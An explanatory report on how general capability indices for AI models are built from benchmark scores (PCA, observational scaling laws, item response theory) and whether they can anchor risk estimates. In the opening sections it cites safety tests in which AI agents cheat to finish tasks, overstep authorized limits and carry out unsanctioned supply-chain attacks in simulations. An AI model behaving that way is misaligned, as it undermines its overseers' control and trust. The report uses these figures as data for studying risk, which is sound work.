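# General capability indices for AI models: how they are built from benchmark scores, and whether they can anchor risk estimates

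## What is a general capability index, and why tie a risk estimate to one?

A general capability index is a single number that estimates how capable an AI model is overall. Researchers compute it from the model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed rules for marking the answers. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Such indices are possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the scores partly repeat the same information. People use the indices mostly to compare models and track progress. A more demanding use is in risk assessment, where an analyst would estimate the danger from a model with a given index score, such as 150, rather than from a particular named model, and then apply the estimate to the next model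 that reaches that score.

### Why risk figures go out of date

Testers measure misbehaviour one model at a time. The security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, and counts the share of runs in which the agent cheats to finish an ordinary task. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated 12 November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Gemini 4 Neon, whose report is dated six days later, cheated in 8.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. OpenAI's safety report for the previous Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September, about eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. A team that spent those weeks carefully measuring the older model would have had good results for a model that was no longer current.

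A rate measured on an old model may also be too high or too low for its successor, and we can't tell which in advance. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a very hard or unsolvable task and checks whether it oversteps the limits set for it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend in a different test, a set of simulated cybersecurity exercises. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Using Sol's rates to predict Astra's would therefore have given too high an estimate on OpenAI's test and too low an estimate on AISI's.

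Such rates can be used to calculate risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. It then splits these terms into risk parameters, which are quantities that someone can estimate. For a cyberattack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. For a model that misbehaves unprompted, one parameter is the chance per task that it deceives its user or cheats. If Gray Swan's rates carried over to real work, which they may not, Gemini 4 Hydrogen would cheat on 1,860 of 10,000 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra on 80.

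Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming (experts trying to draw out harmful behaviour) and uplift studies (people doing a task with and without AI help) as the most comprehensive evidence, but note that it is specific to one model and "quickly becomes obsolete". They therefore take about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and ask experts what value a risk parameter would have if each task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. Interpolating between the answers gives a curve, and any later model can be placed on it by the hardest task it reliably solves. They would have preferred a direct function from capability to risk, but judged it infeasible because the links between the two are too complex, so they rely on expert judgement.

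Their curves depend on particular benchmarks, though, and benchmarks become outdated too. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate, meaning that the top models score near the maximum, in one to three years. An index that outlasts its component benchmarks would keep a curve usable for longer. Tying risk parameters to general capability works only if the rate of a given misbehaviour is a stable function of the index. If it is, every model already tested would supply a data point for the next one, and a first estimate for a new release would need only its index value.

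### Models that took different tests

An index is built from a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark, and the available scores in the cells. The set of benchmarks is called the battery. Real score matrices have many empty cells. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a matrix of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with scores in 42% of the cells. The share of models with a score ranged from 77% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 21% on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of software repair. The gaps follow a pattern because people rarely run old, easy benchmarks on new models, and the newest benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out.

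The scores below, from Epoch AI, give an example of how this distorts a plain average. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, up to research level.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Plain average | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – | 70% | 117 |
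| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 46.5% | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% | 4% | 130 |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 91% | 27% | 59% | 150 |

Llama 2-70B is the weakest of the four models in the table, but it has the highest plain average because it was tested only on the easy benchmark. Counting missing scores as zeros puts GPT-5 first but still leaves Claude 3.5 Sonnet last, at under 3%, far behind Llama 2-70B at 23%. Dropping the benchmarks with missing scores would leave nothing to average, because no benchmark in the table has a score for all four models.

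Comparing models on the tests they share gives a better answer. GPT-4 beats Llama 2-70B on their only shared test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the competition problems, and GPT-5 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both of their shared tests. Together, these comparisons rank the models in the same order as the ECI. The comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 is weak evidence because they scored only 7% and 1%, which is one reason to use dozens of benchmarks instead of three. These comparisons also don't show how far apart the models are. Measuring that requires estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models at the same time.

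### The sigmoid and the logit

Ability in this sense is a latent variable, which analysts can't observe directly and instead infer from the scores it is supposed to explain. To do this, they must assume how scores depend on ability, usually through an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In Epoch AI's version, a model with capability C has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how sharply it rises around that point.

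On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88% and one at 160 should score 98%. Equal gains in capability therefore produce unequal gains in score. Going from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points, but going from 150 to 160 adds only 10, because a model that scores 88% has only 12 points left to gain.

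The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes this squeezing. For the four scores just given it is −2, 0, 2 and 4, which rise in a straight line with capability. The logit also suits misbehaviour rates, since they too lie between 0 and 1. Gray Swan's cheating rates of 18.6%, 8.0% and 0.8% become about −1.5, −2.4 and −4.8, so the step from 8.0% to 0.8% counts as more than twice as large as the step from 18.6% to 8.0%, although it covers fewer percentage points. A straight line through logits can never predict a negative rate, but a measured rate of exactly zero, such as GPT-6 Astra's on OpenAI's test, has no finite logit, so the analyst must go back to the number of trials or apply a small correction.

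R-squared is the usual measure of how well such a line fits. It is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average each time.

### From schoolboys to language models

The idea that one hidden quantity might underlie many test scores predates computers. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared boys' examination results in Classics, French, English and Mathematics at an English preparatory school, along with their talent for music and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. The correlations were all positive, meaning that boys who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Even telling tones apart correlated at 0.66 with Classics and 0.45 with Mathematics, on a scale from −1 to 1.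 Spearman attributed the pattern to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" but declined to discuss what it was.

He also found that such correlations can easily be misleading. In one small series, the raw correlation between sensory discrimination and intelligence was negative, but it rose to 0.41 once he controlled for age. Release date can similarly distort correlations between AI models' benchmark scores, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

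Psychologists now call a table of all-positive correlations a positive manifold. A general factor is the single latent variable that accounts for most of the shared variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that in people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

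Language models entered this literature in 2023 with *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which reported no known earlier empirical study of that structure. The paper analysed the scores of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The field's first answer was therefore several abilities rather than one, although the three factors were correlated.

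Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies to leave 591 models that they considered distinct, with scores on 12 tests. Looser cuts, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and one general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation, well above the human figures. They named the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired expertise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A general factor appears in each analysis, but the tests, models and methods differ, so the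 percentages do not show that it is growing stronger.

### Capability and propensity

All of these tests measure what a model can do, but many risk parameters concern what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) defines a capability as a latent property of which more is always better for success, and a propensity as a systematic tendency to behave in some way. In the context of risk, a propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never tell one.

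Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use risk aversion as an example of a propensity. An agent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A reckless agent takes the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so both do worse on average than they could. The chance of success therefore rises and then falls as risk aversion increases, and the researchers model it as the product of a rising sigmoid and a falling one. Without an upper limit on risk aversion, only the rising sigmoid remains, which is the ordinary capability curve.

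They tested this on six families of language models whose tendencies they had deliberately shifted in one direction or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone, so the capability measure did not already contain all the information about propensity. However, because the tendencies were artificial, the experiment does not show whether the tendencies that models acquire in normal training rise or fall with capability.

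### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for anchoring risk to an index draws on three claims, and discussions of the subject often slide from one to the next.

One claim is that benchmark scores share a single factor. This claim describes only the score matrix, and it has the most evidence behind it. A strong factor can also arise because the benchmarks cover a narrow range of abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the high shared variation as a limitation of current evaluation, a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

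Another claim is that the factor predicts capabilities that no benchmark in the index tests, which might include skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Misuse estimates depend on this claim because they concern how much a model could help an attacker. A general factor makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it, since the untested skill may be an exception to the pattern.

The boldest claim is that the factor predicts misbehaviour. The way an index is built doesn't guarantee this, and greater capability could raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour. A more capable model sees more ways to cheat, but it also has less need to, because it can more often do the task honestly. Developers also train against bad behaviour, which can lower the rate without changing the model's capability. The two tests of GPT-6 Astra both compare it with the same predecessor, so the gap in capability is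 the same, yet the rates moved in opposite directions. If a function from capability to misbehaviour exists, there must be a separate one for each kind of misbehaviour, and perhaps for each test.

Any of these claims may also hold within a model family but fail between families. A family is a set of models from one developer that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size or version. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out a day apart, but their cheating rates differ by a factor of ten. A curve fitted only to OpenAI's models could match them closely and still predict Google's poorly. Researchers can test for this by fitting the relationship with one family left out and checking how well it predicts that family.

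## How do observational scaling laws turn benchmark scores into a capability measure?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Some scaling laws are called observational because they rely on models that other people have already trained and released. Observational scaling laws measure capability with principal component analysis (PCA), which is the simplest way to get a single number per model from a score matrix. They then use that measure to predict how models will do on other tasks.

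### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA replaces the benchmark columns with a few weighted sums of them. The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's average across models and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If models average 50% on a benchmark and the standard deviation is 20 points, a score of 70% becomes +1. The analyst then computes the correlation matrix R, a square table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks, with 1s on the diagonal.

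The analyst then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that maximise the variance of the weighted sum across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would raise the variance. As Jolliffe and Cadima show in *Principal component analysis* (2016), the best weights a satisfy the equation Ra = λa. A list of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of R, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the weighted sum. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the weights for the first principal component (PC1). A model's PC1 score is the sum of its standardised scores, each multiplied by its benchmark's weight. PC2 is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with PC1, and later components follow the same rule.

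Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so k benchmarks have a total variance of k, and PC1 explains a share of λ/k.

Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variation and gives every measurement a weight of the same sign, so it amounts to overall size. PC2 accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. In much the same way, PC1 of language models' benchmark scores amounts to overall capability.

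Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8. By symmetry, PC1 weights them equally, at 1/√3 or about 0.58 each. Multiplying any row of R by these weights gives 0.58 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.58 × 2.6, so the eigenvalue is 2.6 and PC1 explains 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. A model with standardised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 gets a PC1 score of 0.58 × (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.2), or about 1.6.

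If every pair of k benchmarks correlates at r, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + (k − 1)r, a standard result that appears in *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017). PC1's share of the variance is this eigenvalue divided by k, which equals r + (1 − r)/k and approaches r as benchmarks are added. With 40 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, the share is 80.5%.

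Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula still gives a minimum if r is the average correlation. Equal weights always capture that much variance, and PC1 can't capture less because its weights are chosen to capture the most variance. It can capture much more. *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (2021) proves that the largest eigenvalue can be high even when the average correlation is zero, as long as the individual correlations differ enough. For benchmarks that nearly all correlate positively, though, a result such as "one component explains 80% of the variance" mostly restates the average correlation and can't explain why the benchmarks correlate.

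### Three equations and one family term

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses the difficulty of fitting ordinary scaling laws, which relate performance to training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Each model family needs its own law. BLOOM, for example, took about five times as much compute to train as Llama-13B but scored 31% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with Llama-13B's 48%. A typical family has only three to five models, too few to fit a reliable curve, and most researchers can't afford to train more.

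Their solution places a short list of capabilities, S, between compute and performance. Three equations describe the links for a model m in family f:

- **Benchmark scores:** Bᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ. The score on benchmark i is a weighted sum of the model's capabilities.
- **Compute:** Sₘ ≈ θ_f log(Cₘ) + ν_f. Capabilities rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C, at a rate θ_f and from a starting level ν_f that are specific to the family.
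- **Downstream performance:** logit(Yₘ) ≈ β · Sₘ + α. The logit of accuracy Y on some other task is also a weighted sum of the capabilities.

Compute is estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its estimated compute is 8.4 × 10²² operations.

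Substituting the compute equation into the downstream equation gives an ordinary scaling law for each model family, with a slope of β · θ_f and an intercept of β · ν_f + α. The family-specific terms, θ_f and ν_f, appear only in the compute equation because developers may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The downstream equation assumes that two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on a task, whoever made them. A risk estimate tied to an index needs the same assumption to hold for misbehaviour, but Ruan and colleagues tested it only for performance.

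PCA supplies the capabilities directly from benchmark scores, so the method also works for models whose training compute is secret, such as GPT-4.

### What the components contain

The main dataset covers 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. The eight benchmarks test knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing, and Ruan and colleagues filled those gaps with estimates from the first principal component (PC1). PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three components together explained about 97%. PC1 was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, PC2 emphasised mathematics and code, and PC3 mainly reflected programming.

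They centred the columns but did not divide by the standard deviations, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenarios, run from 27% to 89%, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, run only from 32% to 60%. Jolliffe and Cadima note that PCA on standardised data often needs more components to explain the same share of the variance, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the share in the worked example.

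TruthfulQA scores also follow a different pattern from scores on the other tests. In the Pythia family, they fall from 48% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest, while HellaSwag scores rise from 27% to 70%. In the Qwen1.5 family, TruthfulQA scores rise with size, from 38% to 60%. TruthfulQA partly measures knowledge, but it is the closest thing in the battery to a measure of propensity, and whether its scores rose or fell with capability depended on the model family.

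Within model families, PC1 followed the logarithm of training compute with an R-squared above 0.9. This is stronger evidence of a real trend for Pythia and OPT, which have eight models each, than for Llama-2, which has three, because three points often lie close to a line by chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that PC1 is largely a proxy for model size, which could also explain why it follows compute so closely.

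Ruan and colleagues see PC1 as a useful measure in its own right. Single benchmarks separate models only over a limited range, since large models score near the maximum on HellaSwag and small ones score near chance on MMLU. PC1 separates models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. To make the scale easier to read, the researchers also converted capabilities into "Llama-2-equivalent" compute, the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model on a given task.

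### Predicting strong models from weak ones

A curve that fits models already tested may still mispredict new ones, so the researchers fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. Their standard cut-off was the training compute of Llama-2-7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing.

One set of tests covered "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the compute cut-off to a quarter of its usual level because too many of the weaker models were already near perfect. They also removed GSM8K, a test of school word problems, from the benchmarks for those tasks. The benchmark-based curves predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately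 than training compute did.

The fitted curves show why such abilities can look sudden. For three-digit subtraction, the published formula is logit(Y) = 5.50 × log₁₀(C) − 8.92, with C in units of 10²¹ Llama-2-equivalent operations. It gives an accuracy of 2% at C = 8.4 and 84% at C = 84. The curve is smooth, but a researcher with only one model at each end of that range would see a jump.

Agent benchmarks were a harder test because they require a model to act over many steps, which nothing in the battery did. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and AgentBoard (GPT-4). The curves accurately predicted their scores from those of weaker models, despite a gap of more than 10% between the two groups. HumanEval, a programming test, carried the largest weight in the predictions for both benchmarks. These results are direct evidence that a battery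 can predict an ability it doesn't test, but they come from very few held-out models.

The remaining tests asked whether the benefit of a prompting method is predictable. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model worked examples so that it reasons in steps before it answers. Self-consistency adds a vote, taking the most common answer from several attempts. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each method on GSM8K, again leaving that benchmark out of the battery. Their formulas give these accuracies:

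| Method | At Llama-2-7B's compute | At Llama-2-70B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain of thought adds about 10 percentage points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger one. If a method of using models affected a risk parameter as unevenly, an evaluator would need a separate curve for each method.

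Fitting such curves does not require testing every available model. With 12 carefully selected models, the researchers reproduced the trends they had found with all 47, though selecting models at random gave much worse results.

### The predictions use three numbers

The predictions used three principal components, and the researchers chose new weights for every task, so the results give less support to a single capability scale than people often assume. The weights on PC1, PC2 and PC3 were 6.7, −3.2 and −1.4 for word unscrambling, and 6.0, 8.7 and 39.6 for three-digit subtraction. PC3 varies much less than PC1 across models, so its weight of 39.6 exaggerates its influence, but two models with the same PC1 score can still have quite different predicted accuracies.

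Ruan and colleagues compared versions with one to four principal components. Three gave the most reliable predictions across all their tasks, and two or three worked best for the agent benchmarks. PC1 can explain most of the variance in the benchmark scores and still leave out information that matters for a particular task. An analyst who ties a risk parameter to a single index number loses the extra components that made these predictions more reliable.

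### Misses and preregistered predictions

Some predictions were inaccurate. On a task where models transcribe speech sounds into phonetic symbols, the curve did not match the trend among stronger models. The researchers suggest that their set of benchmarks may not cover the skill involved. When they held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench instead of the top 10%, the curve underestimated the stronger models, though it got the general trend right. Training compute was a more competitive predictor on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it predicted the average score reasonably well, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise.

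The compute cut-off used to split the models puts Llama-2-7B in the fitting group and Llama-2-70B in the test group, so the curve is tested on a family that was also used to fit it. This shows whether a trend continues at higher compute, but testing whether it carries over to a new developer would require holding out a whole family.

The preregistered predictions are closer to what a risk analyst must do when a new model is released. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then tested them on 20 models from eight families released by the start of September. One was Llama-3.1-405B, which is far larger than Llama-2-70B. The formulas predicted results on the emergent tasks accurately and the prompting results reasonably well. Predictions for plain prompting were somewhat off but still better than predictions based on compute. Some families, such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2,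 were successors to families already in the data, so this was only partly a test on new developers.

The researchers also fitted new curves for harder benchmarks of science, mathematics and reasoning, and again got better predictions than they did from compute. They left out two other benchmarks because existing open models barely scored above chance on them, and fitting a curve requires at least a few models that can do some of the task. The same limit would apply to a dangerous ability that no current model has.

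### Sloth and the cost of a new family

If every family has its own slope and starting level, fitting the line to predict a larger model's performance before training it requires at least two smaller models from the same family. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) changes the compute equation so that one is enough. Each family keeps its own starting level, which represents its efficiency, but all families share the same slopes.

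Sloth also separates model size from the amount of training data. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens uses the same compute as one with 14 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion, so the original equation doesn't distinguish them. In Sloth, each skill depends on the logarithm of size, the logarithm of tokens and the product of the two. Sloth fits the skills and the scaling law together, whereas the earlier method extracts components first and then relates them to compute. An optional version replaces the fixed sigmoid between skill and score with a learned curve.

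The tests covered 12 benchmarks and 30 families. For each test family, the researchers gave the program only the smallest model and had it predict the larger ones. Sloth often beat the alternatives, which included a version of the PCA method that predicted the components from compute. When the researchers used three skills, they labelled them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge depended strongly on both size and data. The labels are fragile, because the instruction-following interpretation broke down when the researchers allowed a fourth skill.

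Maia Polo and colleagues say the main limitation on prediction is that it requires at least one model from the family. For some benchmarks, using the same starting level for all families worked nearly as well, but an analyst can't assume this will hold for a new task. A similar method for risk would use one slope for all developers and measure at least one model from each to find that developer's starting level.

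### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The 2024 data came before the spread of reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The most thorough update, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), compiles 2,604 scores for 84 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in the model-by-benchmark matrix had a score, so ordinary PCA would not work on the whole matrix. The paper's method, BenchPress, assigns two numbers to each model and each benchmark and adjusts them until their combinations match the logits of the known scores. It then uses the same numbers to estimate the missing scores.

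Two factors explained over 90% of the variation in the largest blocks of scores without gaps. BenchPress recovered deliberately hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In a stricter test on 27 newly released models, it used only data from before each model's release and five of the new model's scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. Many scores came from developers, whose testing conditions differ, but predicting most benchmark scores from a few others still works well on current systems.

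*One Capability or Many?*, a 2026 analysis of economic benchmarks, found that PC1 explained 79.4% of the variance among frontier models, almost the same share as in 2024. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, which implies 12 benchmarks, since 9.53/12 is 79.4%. By the formula for equal correlations, the average correlation between the benchmarks can be no higher than about 0.78. Only the first eigenvalue was larger than random data would produce by chance.

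The link between compute and capability has been less steady. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones on four of six tasks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that the general factor grew strongly with model size, while abilities specific to individual benchmarks grew unevenly or hardly at all. Size and compute are therefore poor substitutes for measured scores, especially when the risk depends on one skill.

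Agents' scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed scores on 54 benchmarks. With eight models in the same harness, PC1 explained 73.7% of the variance, though so few models can't support many separate components. With all 16 combinations of model and harness, PC1's share fell to 67.1%, and a second component, which the analysis attributes to the harness, explained 10.1%. An agent's capability score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and it can change when only the harness changes.

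## How does item response theory estimate a model's ability from single questions?

PCA works on benchmark averages, so every question in a benchmark counts equally. Item response theory (IRT) uses results on individual questions instead. It is a family of statistical formulas, first developed for school and psychological tests, that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale.

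### Ability, difficulty, slope and guessing

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook draft from Stanford, set out three standard versions. Each gives the probability P that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly, using the sigmoid σ:

- One-parameter logistic, or Rasch: P = σ(θ − b). Questions differ only in their difficulty, b.
- Two-parameter logistic: P = σ(a(θ − b)). Each question also has its own slope, a.
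- Three-parameter logistic: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate that even a hopeless test-taker reaches.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, c is about 0.25. Suppose such a question has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with an ability of −2 has a 12% chance of answering correctly under the two-parameter formula and 34% under the three-parameter one. Guessing also changes what difficulty means, because a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

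Of the three formulas, only the Rasch formula gives the same comparison between two models on every question. The logit of P is just θ − b, so the difficulty cancels when an analyst subtracts one model's logit from another's on the same question. If one model's ability is one unit higher, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every question. Followers of Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who championed the formula, see this property as a requirement for any real measurement and would throw out questions with unusual slopes, while other statisticians keep those questions and estimate the slopes.

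### Fitting models and questions together

The score matrix now has a column per question and holds only ones and zeros. The analyst looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. In the simplest routine that Truong and Koyejo describe, every ability and difficulty estimate starts at zero. If a model answered more questions correctly than its current ability predicts, the program raises that ability. If more models than predicted answered a question correctly, it lowers the question's difficulty. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

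This joint fitting biases the difficulty estimates when each model has answered only a few questions, though the bias is small beyond about a hundred. A common alternative treats the abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over them while estimating the questions' properties. A separate problem is that the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Analysts usually add a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities are rare, to keep the estimate finite. The estimated ability of a new model that gets everything right therefore depends partly on the prior.

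The answers also don't determine the scale. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of success on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2. If the analyst multiplies all abilities and difficulties by ten, adds 130 to each, and divides all slopes by ten, the model moves to 140 and the question to 130 with a slope of 0.2, but the chance is still 88%. The analyst must therefore choose an origin and a unit, for example by giving the calibration models (those used to fit the questions) an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ECI, which applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, fixes its scale by placing two named models at 130 and 150. Only differences on such a scale are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not twice as able as one at 75.

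The method assumes that a single ability underlies all of a model's answers. It also assumes local independence, which means that once you know a model's ability, its answer to one question doesn't help you predict its answer to another. Several questions about the same passage can violate this second assumption. The fit then counts the same evidence more than once, which makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

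AI models are also unusual test-takers because many are closely related and, as Truong and Koyejo point out, the "population" is the set of models researchers chose to evaluate. A question's difficulty and slope therefore partly reflect that choice.

### Two right answers out of three

Suppose two models each answer two of three questions correctly, but not the same two.

| Question | Difficulty | Slope | Model A | Model B |
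|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | wrong | right |

Under the Rasch formula, which does not use the slopes, both models get the same ability estimate. The best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. For two right answers on questions of these difficulties, that is about 0.80. Model B gets no extra credit for solving the hardest question, because both models were given the same three questions and the formula uses only the total number of right answers.

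The two-parameter formula replaces the total with the sum of the slopes of the questions answered correctly. The logarithm of the likelihood shows why. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [Y·a(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))].

In the log-likelihood, only the term θ·ΣaY contains both the answers and the ability. ΣaY is the sum of the slopes of the questions a model answered correctly, which is 2 + 1 = 3 for model A and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for model B. The best estimate is the ability at which the expected sum equals the actual sum, about 1.18 for model A and −0.92 for model B.

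Model A gets a much higher ability estimate than model B, even though only model B solved the hard question. Question 1 separates weak models from strong ones sharply, so failing it is strong evidence of low ability. Success on question 3 depends much less on ability, so a right answer there may be luck. With only three questions, both estimates are very rough.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show the same arithmetic in real data. They plotted estimated ability against plain average score for questions on government and politics. The points fell into several curved bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral, a family of open models. Two models from different families can therefore have the same ability estimate but different average scores. When they weighted each question by its slope in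 the average, the bands nearly merged. They warn that the fitting equation forces this merger, so it is not evidence that the families no longer differ.

### When the average score is enough

HELM, a collection of language tasks, now includes a testing method based on the Rasch formula. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted the formula to 183 models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested its predictions on answers left out of the fit. They used AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The average AUC was 0.85 on the fitted answers and 0.83 on the left-out ones, so one number per model and one per question can predict a single answer fairly well.

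If every model answers the same questions, Rasch ability depends only on the total score, so it must rank models in the same order as the plain average. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the two rankings were identical, and ability correlated with the average at 0.99. The correlation fell short of 1 only because the relation between ability and score is curved.

The Rasch formula therefore gives no new information about the ranking when every model has answered every question. IRT helps when models have answered different questions, because it corrects for some sets being harder. The two-parameter formula can also change the ranking on a shared test, as the worked example shows, but only if the slopes differ enough. IRT also lets testers ask far fewer questions.

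### Choosing the next question

Some questions tell a tester much more about a given model than others. Fisher information measures how much, and for the two-parameter formula it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The information from a question peaks at a²/4, where a is the question's slope, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, such a question gives about as much information as 13 questions that the model would answer correctly 98% of the time. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reach a standard error of 0.3, one of the stopping points Truong and Koyejo suggest, a tester needs at least 45 questions with a slope of 1, or 12 with a slope of 2.

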